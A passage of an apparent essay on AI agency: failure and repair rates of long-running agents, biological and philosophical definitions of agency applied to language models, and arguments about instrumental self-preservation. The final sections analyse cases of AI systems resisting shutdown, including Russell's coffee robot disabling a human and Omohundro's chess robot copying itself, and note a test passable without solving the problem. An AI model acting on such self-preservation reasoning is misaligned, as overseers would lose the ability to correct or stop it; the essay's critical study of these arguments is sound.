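Repair makes a much bigger difference. With a constant failure rate, the mean time to failure is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 14.4 hours. If each repair takes half an hour, the agent runs for an average of 14.4 hours, stops for half an hour and starts again. The share of time it spends running is

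14.4 / (14.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.97.

It fails about 48 times in the month and loses about a day to repairs. The share of time it runs depends only on the ratio of repair time to running time, so an agent that failed ten times as often would also run 97 per cent of the time if each repair took three minutes.

Who does the repairs therefore matters a great deal. If the agent relied on a person who checked it once a day, it would wait about 12 hours on average for a repair and run only about 54 per cent of the time. In Nijkamp and colleagues' harness, engineers assigned this upkeep to the system. If the main session dies, a watchdog program restarts it from the last saved state without waiting for a person, though it stops trying after repeated restarts.

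The calculation also assumes that every failure can be repaired. If some cannot, the chance of still being in operation after 30 days and about 48 failures falls quickly:

| Failures that end the run for good | Chance of lasting 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | about 62% |
| 1 in 20 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10 | under 1% |

A system also has to detect a failure before anything can repair it. A crash is easy to detect, but an agent that has drifted from its goal, or that believes its stock has arrived when it hasn't, may keep running and report good progress. Counting these hours as running time would make the 97 per cent figure badly misleading. Nijkamp and colleagues tried to catch such errors by having a separate model session, with no memory of the conversation, review plans and evidence at set points. The reviewer found, for example, that a planned test could be passed without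 solving the problem it was meant to test.

A long-horizon task requires better recovery from failures than a series of short ones. An assistant that crashes while booking a table can start that booking again and lose only a few minutes. An agent working on a 30-day task would almost never finish if it started over after every failure, so it has to save its progress and be able to trust what it saved.

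### Is the failure rate constant?

METR's results allow a partial test of the assumption that the risk of failure is the same for each minute of human work a task requires. If it were, every model's 50 per cent horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of about 5.5. METR's curve could have given a ratio of 3.1 if success had fallen more steeply with task length.

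For GPT-5, then, success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. At ten times the 50 per cent horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while a logistic curve that fits both of GPT-5's horizons gives about 13 per cent. On short tasks, the model does worse than a constant failure rate would suggest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the failure rate per minute of task length were constant, a model that succeeded on half of all 30-minute tasks should succeed on about 95 per cent of 2-minute ones, but Fithian's curve implies a much smaller difference. It also implies that raising the time horizon from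 3 to 30 minutes was a far smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on each task, it would get the same result in all six attempts on only about one task in 32.

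This limits what repair by retrying can achieve. Suppose an agent can try each task three times and can tell when it has succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, it would complete 87.5 per cent of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50 per cent chance per attempt on the mixed third, it would complete about 62.5 per cent, and no number of further attempts would take it above two thirds. Retrying helps when a failure was due to chance, but an agent that lacks a skill or piece of information needs a different method, a stronger model or a person's help. Nijkamp and colleagues' harness returns failed work with feedback and, after a second failure, passes it to a more capable model.

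METR's data compare different tasks, so they do not show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a single run goes on. The risk could rise, because an error in the agent's notes can cause later errors. It could also fall, as the risk of one kind of failure did when Nijkamp and colleagues' harness acquired its guard against workers that quit early. Measuring how the risk changes would require records of when failures occur in many long runs, including failures the agent did not notice.

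## Self-maintenance as what makes a system an agent

A watchdog program can restart a crashed AI session, but the session did not build the watchdog, and the model and its files would still exist if the session were never restarted. A bacterium, by contrast, replaces the proteins that carry out its chemical reactions as they wear out, using other proteins that it also made. If it permanently stopped doing this, it would soon cease to exist.

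The bacterium's repairs are constitutive self-maintenance, which makes a system the individual it is. The watchdog's restarts are assigned upkeep, which somebody designed the system to carry out. Some philosophers and biologists think that a system must maintain itself in the constitutive sense to be an agent. If they are right, the thermostat and the coding agent are tools that people describe as agents, rather than simple agents.

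### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, to describe how a living cell is organised. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components it needs to continue and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to keep reacting. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and other firms build its machines.

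An autopoietic system still needs supplies from outside. A cell takes in sugar and expels waste, but it makes the machinery that processes the sugar.

Autopoiesis explains how a system produces itself, but not what the system does. A cell that only drifts through a pond might meet the definition, so an account of agency also has to cover behaviour.

### Who draws the boundary?

In their influential 2009 paper *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde found that existing definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derived three conditions for agency, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

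Individuality requires that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are bolted together, but people still decide what counts as the robot, usually by what they want it to do. A cell makes its own boundary, so the boundary doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with a regress argument. If an observer has to mark out the agent, that observer must already be an individual, and another observer would have to mark it out. The regress can end only with something that individuates itself.

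Like Luck and d'Inverno's regress of goals, this argument shows less than it seems to. It shows that some individuals must define themselves if there are any observers, but not that every agent must, since a robot could be an agent even if people drew its boundary.

### The diver

Interactional asymmetry requires that the agent be a source of its own activity. This is hard to explain by saying that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight wing movements, yet gliding to a perch still seems to be something the bird does. It is also hard to explain by looking for changes in the agent that regularly come before changes in its surroundings, because gravity and the air act in nearly the same way on someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it, except for a split second at the top.

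Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent modulates the interaction, which means that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They express this in three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during an interval *T*

Here *S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of the environment. The top two equations give the rate at which each state changes, and they are symmetrical because each rate depends on both states. *Q* is the set of conditions that govern the interaction, and *p* is the part of *Q* that the agent can alter. The last equation breaks the symmetry because, for a limited time, the agent's state changes *p*.

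Before a dive, *S* includes the diver's posture and muscle tension, *E* includes the rock underfoot, and *Q* includes the fact that the rock is holding the diver up. When the diver's legs push, this change in *S* alters *p*, and the diver goes from standing to falling freely. The top two equations then describe the descent, which needs no further push. Someone who slips enters the same free fall, but crumbling rock or a gust of wind causes the change in *p*. The result also depends on the rest of *Q*, since the same push a metre back from the edge would produce only a small jump.

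Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as one more variable, and that treating it as a variable may remove the asymmetry from the equations. They think the diver's relation to the cliff edge is hard to rewrite this way, but they would like a more principled test.

The modulation requirement also excludes little on its own. A thermostat meets it by turning the heater on and off, which changes a condition of the thermostat's interaction with the air. The account therefore needs its other requirements to exclude the thermostat.

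### Tremors, kittens and bacteria

Few people would call the hand tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease an action, even though the person is an individual and the tremor comes from their own body. Barandiaran and colleagues explain this by saying that the movement is not subject to any norm. Unlike an action, a tremor cannot succeed or fail, much as a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

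The norm also has to come from the system itself. An observer can judge that a robot has done well or badly, but that judgment reflects only what the observer wanted. In a living thing, some norms follow from how it is built. A cell's reactions must run in a certain way for the cell to survive, so conditions can be good or bad for the cell regardless of what any observer thinks.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several interactions:

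| Interaction | Is the system an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

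In osmosis, water passes through a cell's membrane because the concentrations on the two sides differ. This may help the cell, but the cell does nothing to bring it about. A kitten warmed by contact with its mother benefits, since it has to stay warm to live, but the mother controls the contact.

The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so anyone asking whether a system is an agent, on this account, should also ask which interaction is meant. A person with a tremor is an agent when they reach for a glass, and the kitten is presumably one when it crawls towards its mother.

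### The full definition

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would produce all three properties. A system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling with its environment if it meets two requirements:

1. *S* is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if isolated. The network also depends on certain conditions in the environment.
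2. *S* modulates the coupling in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

The mutual dependence makes *S* an individual regardless of whether an observer treats it as one. Because the network can break down, it has viability conditions, which must hold for the system to keep existing as the same system. These conditions determine what counts as success or failure for the system. A bacterium that runs out of energy stops making its membrane, so finding food is a success for the bacterium, not only for a biologist watching it.

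The definition does not require life. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or social habits. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, living things that must regulate their surroundings to survive are agents, but other kinds of agent may be possible.

The bacterium is a less straightforward example than it appears in the table. There, its swimming depends on its metabolism, but some bacteria also respond to a chemical through receptors that work the same way whether or not the cell can use the chemical. This response usually helps the cell because evolution shaped it, but the cell's present needs don't guide it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat adaptive behaviour that, like a reflex, works independently of the rest of the organism.

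*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) distinguishes establishing a norm from following it. A bacterium's chemistry determines which substances are poisonous to it, and this establishes a norm of avoiding them. If the bacterium has no receptor for one of these poisons and swims into it, it fails to follow that norm.

Behaviour can follow such a norm by responding directly to the metabolism. Egbert (2012) studies this in the doctoral thesis *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, using computer models of protocells, which are simplified precursors of living cells. A protocell can continue what it is doing while its metabolism runs well and do something else when its metabolism does not. This rule could let a protocell cope with a food or poison that its ancestors never met, because it responds to the substance's effect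 on its metabolism.

### The case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the 2009 conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They conclude that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

On individuality, they argue that a language model neither produces nor sustains itself, since people build and maintain it. They find it hard even to say what the individual would be. The text passing through the network is a poor candidate because it changes with every request, and so is the fixed set of operations, because it transforms whatever it receives. The hardware is no better, since it works the same way whether it is running a language model or something else.

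On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that nothing is at stake for the model. A bacterium dies if it stops acting, whereas a model is unchanged after giving a useless answer. Training pushed the model towards some answers and away from others, but its developers chose the measure of error. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can identify a mistake when asked about it, but often repeats it until then. They call its output "purpose-structured" because the model learned from text people wrote for their own purposes.

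On asymmetry, they describe the model as reactive because a prompt starts it and it has no internal state. They accept that this is only partly true, since each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Software that adds memory, planning and tools increases this effect.

### What memory and tools change

This argument is strongest against a model without a harness. Adding a harness makes the most difference to asymmetry. An agent with saved notes has an internal state, so the claim that it has none no longer holds. It can also change the conditions of its later interactions. Suppose an assistant sets an alert for a drop in a flight's price. The airline's prices then determine when the assistant runs, much as gravity takes over from the diver, but the assistant created that arrangement. If nobody told it to set the alert, it seems to modulate its coupling with the airline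 in the sense of the 2009 equations.

The claim about recognising mistakes is also out of date for many agents. A coding agent that sees a test fail can try again unprompted. The underlying point about norms still holds, though, because the tests reflect what the developer wants. The run ends whether the repair is good or bad, and the agent is no worse off if it fails. Even in the simulated vending business, running out of money would have harmed the business, not the agent that managed it.

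If an agent's owner would switch it off after poor results, its continued operation depends on its performance. But a threat alone does not mean that a system follows a norm, since an ice cube on a hot day is under threat too. The agent would also have to regulate its behaviour in response to the threat, and not merely so that it can finish a task.

Individuality is the hardest condition for such agents to meet. A file of notes stays on a disk whether or not the agent runs, so it does not degrade in isolation as an enzyme does. But a note can become less useful over time. In Dou and colleagues' example of the expense reports, the stored procedure makes the agent's later submissions possible, and when submissions fail after the website changes, the agent revises the procedure. This is a small loop of mutual dependence, but the agent relies mostly on the model's weights and the servers, and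 it maintains neither.

One might reply that no organism makes everything it needs either. Bacteria depend on sugar they didn't produce, and people depend on vitamins and sometimes pacemakers. If depending on outside supplies ruled out agency, there would be no agents. The 2009 definition avoids this result by allowing the network to depend on its environment, but it doesn't specify how much of the network the system has to maintain. A person with a pacemaker still makes nearly all of their own body, while an AI agent makes almost none of the machinery that runs it. An AI agent that paid for its own servers and trained its own replacement weights would be much closer to the person.

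The definition might also pick out a larger individual than the agent. An assistant brings in subscriptions, the subscriptions pay for servers, and the servers run the assistant. Each of these processes would stop without the others, but they also depend on the company's staff and customers. The best candidate for a self-maintaining system may therefore be the business, with the assistant as one of its parts.

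Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain some control over his life. The comparison illustrates why they think memory is not enough to make a system an agent. The character is still a living person when he loses his notes, but adding notes to a model does not give it a body to keep alive.

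### Does it matter what the system is made of?

Functionalists hold that mental properties depend on how a system's states respond to inputs, affect one another and produce outputs. Someone who reads a forecast of rain and picks up an umbrella has combined information about the weather with information about umbrellas. If a machine's states play the same role, functionalists don't think that being built by engineers or running on silicon is a reason to deny it the same mental property.

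Barandiaran and Almendros discuss this view, along with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's related claim that AI systems have agency without intelligence. They object that it counts too many things as actions. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, while being blown towards it by the wind is an event, and a machine's output might be either.

A functionalist can accept that distinction and explain it differently. Reaching for the bicycle is an action because a goal controls the movement and would correct it if the bicycle moved. A coding agent's edits meet the same condition. The bicycle example shows that not every output is an action, but it does not show that self-maintenance is what turns an output into an action.

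Part of the functionalist objection, however, does not apply to the 2009 definition. The definition concerns how a system is organised now, so a system can qualify whatever its origin. If a chemist assembled a working bacterium from bottled chemicals, the bacterium would be an agent as soon as it began maintaining itself and swimming towards food. This makes the definition less restrictive than Dretske's or Butlin's, which requires a history of learning. The 2009 definition also does not require any particular material.

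The disagreement is about which kind of organisation matters for agency. A functionalist can describe self-maintenance as one more function and deny that an agent needs it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that without it there is no fact about what counts as success for the system itself. Their view is most persuasive for very simple systems. A thermostat's set point is plainly somebody else's standard, and it is hard to see what besides self-maintenance could make warmth matter to the thermostat. Their view is less persuasive for a system that can represent a goal, compare it with others and explain why it dropped one of them.

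### Does the account demand too much?

People go on hunger strike, run into burning buildings to save strangers and doodle in their notes. If every action had to help maintain the body, these would not be actions.

Defenders of the account reply that a person maintains more than a body. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through what the person does. For example, someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher writes papers, which keeps them a philosopher. On this view, a hunger striker could be maintaining a political commitment while damaging their health.

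This reply accommodates the examples but makes it easier for machines to qualify as agents. If an identity made of habits can supply norms, an AI agent might acquire norms from a long record of its own behaviour, even though it has no metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that a person's habits are precarious and that the person's whole organisation helps sustain them. Whether an AI agent has such norms would then be an empirical question about that agent, and the fact that it isn't alive would no longer settle it.

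The account is also stricter than ordinary usage. A program that plans and carries out a month of work is not an agent on this account, while a bacterium may be one. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models with suitable additions may already count as autonomous agents if the term just means automatic systems that do many tasks well. Their claim is about a stronger kind of agency, so it does not contradict definitions that count the coding agent as an agent. But it implies that skill at long tasks cannot show that a system has the stronger kind.

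### Or too little?

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make the opposite complaint. They group the 2009 account with others that identify agency with robust goal-directedness or adaptive self-stabilisation, and argue that persistence is too easy to achieve to count as agency, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all be stable.

A candle flame is a better counterexample to the 2009 definition than a thermostat, because the definition excludes systems whose norms come only from outside. The flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Each process would stop without the others. One could argue that the flame does not modulate its air supply, because the draught is part of burning, but the definition leaves this to judgement.

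López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other accounts tend to merge:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints that keep it going, such as the enzymes that steer a cell's reactions. A flame does not produce its own wick.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system tends to maintain or recover the conditions it needs to remain viable.
- **Agency:** the system adjusts its dealings with the environment in light of what may happen, using an internal structure that it produces and maintains.
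- **Open-endedness:** the system can change which things it senses, what it can do and what counts as relevant to it.

Agency therefore requires anticipation as well as self-maintenance. A bacterium would show anticipation if it responded to one sugar by making the enzymes for another that usually comes later. A weather program also predicts, but it uses a model that its developers supplied.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose ways to test for these conditions. An investigator would first specify the behaviour, boundary and timescale, then map which parts of the system produce or maintain which others. The investigator would then disrupt a part and see whether the system restores it. If an outside engineer has to restore it, the claim of self-maintenance is weaker. Finally, the investigator would repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and timescales to see whether the result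 holds.

One of their measures, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns what they call interpreters, the parts that connect a signal to a consequence, such as a receptor that makes a cell turn when it detects sugar. The index is the share of these parts, weighted by their importance to viability, that the system both depends on and maintains itself. Suppose an assistant relies on its model's weights, its email connection and a procedure it wrote, and their importances, measured by tests, are 6, 3 and 1. If it maintains only the procedure, its index is 1/10. A bacterium should score much higher because it makes its own receptors.

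These tests would make disputes about AI agents more precise. An agent may write a new procedure to replace a deleted one, but it cannot do anything without its weights. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their measures as a first step and say none is sufficient alone. The measurements also depend on where the investigator draws the boundary, which was the problem individuality was meant to solve.

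### How much does survival depend on information?

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) ask how much of the information a system's state carries about its environment helps the system to continue existing. Their approach applies to any physical system.

They begin with a viability function, a number that expresses how far the system still exists. Their main choice is negative entropy,

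*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x*. If the system is certain to be in one particular state, *V* is zero. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight states, *V* is −3 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose this measure because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a system whose state is very uncertain is probably no longer alive.

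They then scramble the link between the system and its surroundings and compare the results after a chosen time:

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks last about as long as before, so information about their surroundings has almost no value to them. Moving a hurricane to another equally warm patch of ocean makes little difference to its survival over the next hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if someone moves it to another forest, because its memories no longer match the hiding places. Information can also have negative value. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would be more likely to survive if its senses were scrambled.

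The total amount of information a system has can be misleading. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that do not affect its survival. Only the bit about food is meaningful in their sense. They measure meaningful information by scrambling as much of the system's information as possible without lowering its viability, then measuring what is left. They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of meaningful information.

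Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. The forager moves across a flat area, uses up fuel, and turns towards food that comes within range of its sensor. It dies when the fuel runs out. They define viability as its expected lifetime.

Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise η to the direction it turned. With η = 0 the forager heads straight for the food, and with η = 1 it picks a direction at random. When it detects food, it gains log₂(1/η) bits of information, so with η = 1/8 it gets 3 bits and turns to within 22.5 degrees of the right direction. They ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

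A little noise had almost no effect on how long the foragers lived, but beyond a critical level, their expected lifetime fell sharply. It makes sense that a little noise did not matter much, because a forager can collect food within a certain radius and does not need the information that extra precision gives it.

One could apply the same method to the cases discussed here. Scrambling a thermostat's temperature readings would leave the room too hot or too cold, but the thermostat would last about as long. Scrambling what a coding agent knows about a bug would spoil the repair but have little effect on whether the agent kept running. On this measure, neither system has much information that matters to its own existence.

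The personal assistant is harder to classify. If its records of a user's preferences were scrambled, the user might cancel the subscription, and the assistant would stop running for that user. The information therefore contributes to the assistant's survival, although the user and the company maintain it. To separate self-maintenance from maintenance by others, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest also measuring the information a system's surroundings have about it, as when an artificial pancreas reads a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. A system that lasts mainly because others monitor it would score highly on that measure.

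Neither measure shows that a system maintains itself in the constitutive sense. Sowinski and colleagues' forager has information that prolongs its life, but it never builds or repairs anything, and its programmers decided that an empty tank means death. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They also note that negative entropy does not track identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. The measures do provide a way to find out which information a system needs, once somebody has defined what counts as its survival.

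### Habits that maintain themselves

If agency does not require life, it should be possible to build a nonliving agent. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) look for an example in a simulated robot's habits.

Their model works like a trail across a field. The more people walk along it, the less grass grows there, and the more likely the next person is to take the same route. The robot's controller stores many records, each with a position, a velocity and a weight. The position is a combination of sensor readings and motor settings, the velocity is how that combination was changing when the robot was last there, and the weight affects how much influence the record has. When the robot returns to a similar situation, the records push it to behave as it did before, which strengthens the pattern. Nobody rewards the robot or tells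 it which behaviour to repeat.

Under some conditions, the robot settles into patterns of behavior that keep themselves going. Each pattern involves the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings, and it fades if the robot stops performing it. Egbert and Barandiaran compare these habits to living things, which also last only as long as their activity continues.

Later work at the University of Auckland applied the 2009 definition to the same kind of model. It concluded that some structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist.

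In this work, the habit is the candidate for an agent, not the robot. The robot does not maintain its motors, and the simulation depends on a computer that it does nothing to sustain. Whether this matters depends on the level of description. A person's habits also depend on a brain that the habits did not build, and the 2009 definition allows self-maintaining networks at several levels at once.

Language-model agents show something a little like these trails. In the investment experiments, a record of past trades seemed to make similar trades more likely, and those trades extended the record. But this could just be repetition, because nobody has shown that the pattern adjusts the agent's dealings with its environment to keep itself going, which the definition also requires.

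### Robots that repair and grow

Robots can maintain more of themselves than programs can. Some legged robots find a new way to walk after losing part of a leg, but they don't repair the leg.

In 2025, Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University built robots from bar-shaped modules. Each module can lengthen and shorten, and magnets at its ends join it to others. Single modules can assemble into flat shapes and then into three-dimensional robots, which can pick up more modules and discard broken ones. One four-cornered robot added a spare module, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two thirds faster.

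The engineers call this process robot metabolism. It partly resembles biological metabolism, because the robot takes material from its surroundings and makes it part of its body, and the new part can help it collect more. If a robot detected its failing modules and searched for replacements, it would regulate its behaviour according to its physical condition, as Egbert's protocells do.

However, the modules come ready-made, each with its own motors and electronics, so the robot can replace one only while someone else is making them. A bacterium breaks down sugar and builds proteins from the pieces, including the proteins that carry out both processes. In López-Díaz and Gershenson's terms, the robot can restore its structure but cannot regenerate the parts that do the restoring. A robot that could make new modules from raw materials, with tools it could also make, would meet that standard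 far better, whether or not anyone regarded it as alive.

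## Self-preservation as a means to a task

A hospital delivery robot might go to its charging point whenever its battery runs low. The trip is assigned upkeep if engineers wrote a rule requiring it. It is instrumental self-preservation if the robot planned the trip because it has medicine to deliver and would otherwise stop halfway. A bacterium swimming towards sugar behaves similarly, but its feeding is constitutive self-maintenance because it sustains the processes that make the bacterium what it is.

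Since the behaviour is so similar, the best way to tell the three apart is to change the circumstances:

| | Assigned upkeep | Instrumental self-preservation | Constitutive self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | An instruction or a design | Another goal that needs the system to be running | The processes that make up the system |
| When the task is over | Continues while the rule applies | Stops, unless another goal needs the system | Continues |
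| When an equally good replacement is ready | Continues while the rule applies | Loses its point | Continues |

One system can do more than one of these. The hospital robot could follow a charging rule and also plan extra stops before a long delivery. Maintaining a service, such as by revising an outdated procedure for filing expenses, is different because it need not keep the agent itself running.

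### No coffee if switched off

The idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep operating is usually traced to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and that it might also break into other machines and copy itself. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the claim, arguing that some means, including survival, are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

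The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation as a means to a task with a robot that fetches coffee. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes his version, in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the human. Russell says the robot will necessarily press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though it has no built-in survival instinct.

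The reasoning fits in one line. Let *q* be the chance that somebody switches the agent off unless it intervenes. Let *p*ₒₙ be the chance that its goal is achieved if it keeps running, *p*ₒ𝒻𝒻 the chance if it does not, and *c* the cost of intervening, in the same units. Intervening is worthwhile if

*q*(*p*ₒₙ − *p*ₒ𝒻𝒻) > *c*.

If *q* is 0.1, *p*ₒₙ is 0.95 and *p*ₒ𝒻𝒻 is 0.05, the left side is 0.09. If a colleague would probably bring the coffee anyway, so that *p*ₒ𝒻𝒻 is 0.9, the left side falls to 0.005.

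The argument therefore needs four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal.
2. It can represent the fact that someone may switch it off, and what would follow.
3. The goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps running.
4. The agent has a way to stay on that costs less than it gains.

Russell's "necessarily" relies on the last premise. Suppose the coffee is ten steps away and the robot has a 1 per cent chance of being switched off at each step. It succeeds about 90 per cent of the time if it goes straight there. If it first spends one step pressing the button, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. But if each step of delay makes the coffee worth 10 per cent less, pressing the button gives a value of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, slightly less than the 0.90 from going straight there.

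Resisting shutdown can also conflict with other things the agent cares about. If its goal is to bring coffee without overriding anybody, it fails if it disables a person who tries to switch it off. An agent that is unsure whether its plan is what people want also has less reason to resist, since the person switching it off may know better.

### After the task

Once a coding agent has fixed its bug and reported back, *p*ₒₙ and *p*ₒ𝒻𝒻 are equal. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so even a tiny cost makes resistance pointless. If fixing the bug was the agent's only goal, it has no further reason to stay on.

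An agent's reason to preserve itself can disappear before the task is done if something else can finish the work. In the ten-day experiment that Nijkamp and colleagues ran, the main model's sessions ended more than 200 times, and each new session continued from the saved files. A goal gives an agent reason to protect whatever will carry on the work, which need not be the agent itself. It could even give an agent reason to hand over to a better successor, whereas a replacement would not help the bacterium.

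Omohundro's chess robot is different because it always has another game to play. Some of the formal support for his argument also concerns goals that never end. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of problems, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions when agents maximise their average reward over an unlimited run.

Bostrom gives a counterexample in which an agent never stops, even though its task is finite. The agent has to make a fixed number of paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a small chance that it miscounted, so it checks. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes the crucial step, that the agent will keep testing as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility. The agent has to be running to check, so it always has some reason to stay on.

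Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it has failed, and each check finds and repairs half of the remaining errors. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025, and so on. If there is no penalty for checking, every further check is worth doing. With a penalty of 0.0001 per check, the agent stops after three, because the fourth would add only 0.0000625.

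One possible repair is to ask only for a certain probability of success, say 99 per cent. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggests that this would not work, because the agent could never be sure that it had reached 99 per cent. But the agent could stop without being sure if it had a rule that ends the run when its own estimate reaches 99 per cent, just as the payroll program exits after the last payment without checking whether the payments went out. The regress arises only if the agent is trying to maximise the chance that it has met the condition.

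A deadline can remove the problem even for an agent that maximises. If the coffee is due by ten o'clock, nothing the agent does at eleven can affect whether the coffee arrived in time. Bostrom's case therefore shows that a finite quantity is not enough to make a task bounded, because it also matters how the agent decides when to stop.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that survival may often be useful but denies that this makes an agent likely to pursue it. He points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. Predicting what an agent will do requires considering what the agent would give up, the risks and the alternatives.

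Gallow tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. He represents her desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. He then treats the function as randomly chosen and asks which actions it would make rational. If two actions in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each one. Gallow concludes that we should not think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival.

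Gallow does find that Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim about preserving desires, arguing that a rational agent need not keep its goals to achieve them.) The bias towards having more choices later restores part of Omohundro's argument. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets Sia choose among three others. If she values the four outcomes at random, the best is equally likely to be any of them, so she should stay on three times out of four. Gallow says that having more choices is not the same as surviving, but accepts that the two can overlap in particular decisions. They overlap when an agent could be switched off, since that would end its choices.

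Real AI systems don't get their desires at random, and Gallow grants that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task, which supports both sides of the debate. Gallow says that if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. But she still has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way home.

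Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If a second robot would fetch the milk whenever the first one failed, it is unclear whether the first promotes the delivery by staying on. It does compared with a world that has no robots, but not compared with what would happen if someone switched it off.

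### When death scores zero

An agent that maximises reward can even have a reason to end its own operation. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for an idealised agent related to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI is too demanding for any real computer to run.

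In this model, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, by which they mean that the agent observes nothing more and takes no further actions:

*L* = 1 − Σ ν(*e*),

where ν(*e*) is the probability of observation *e*, given the agent's history and the action it is about to take. If the probabilities after some action add up to 0.97, that action carries a 3 per cent chance of death.

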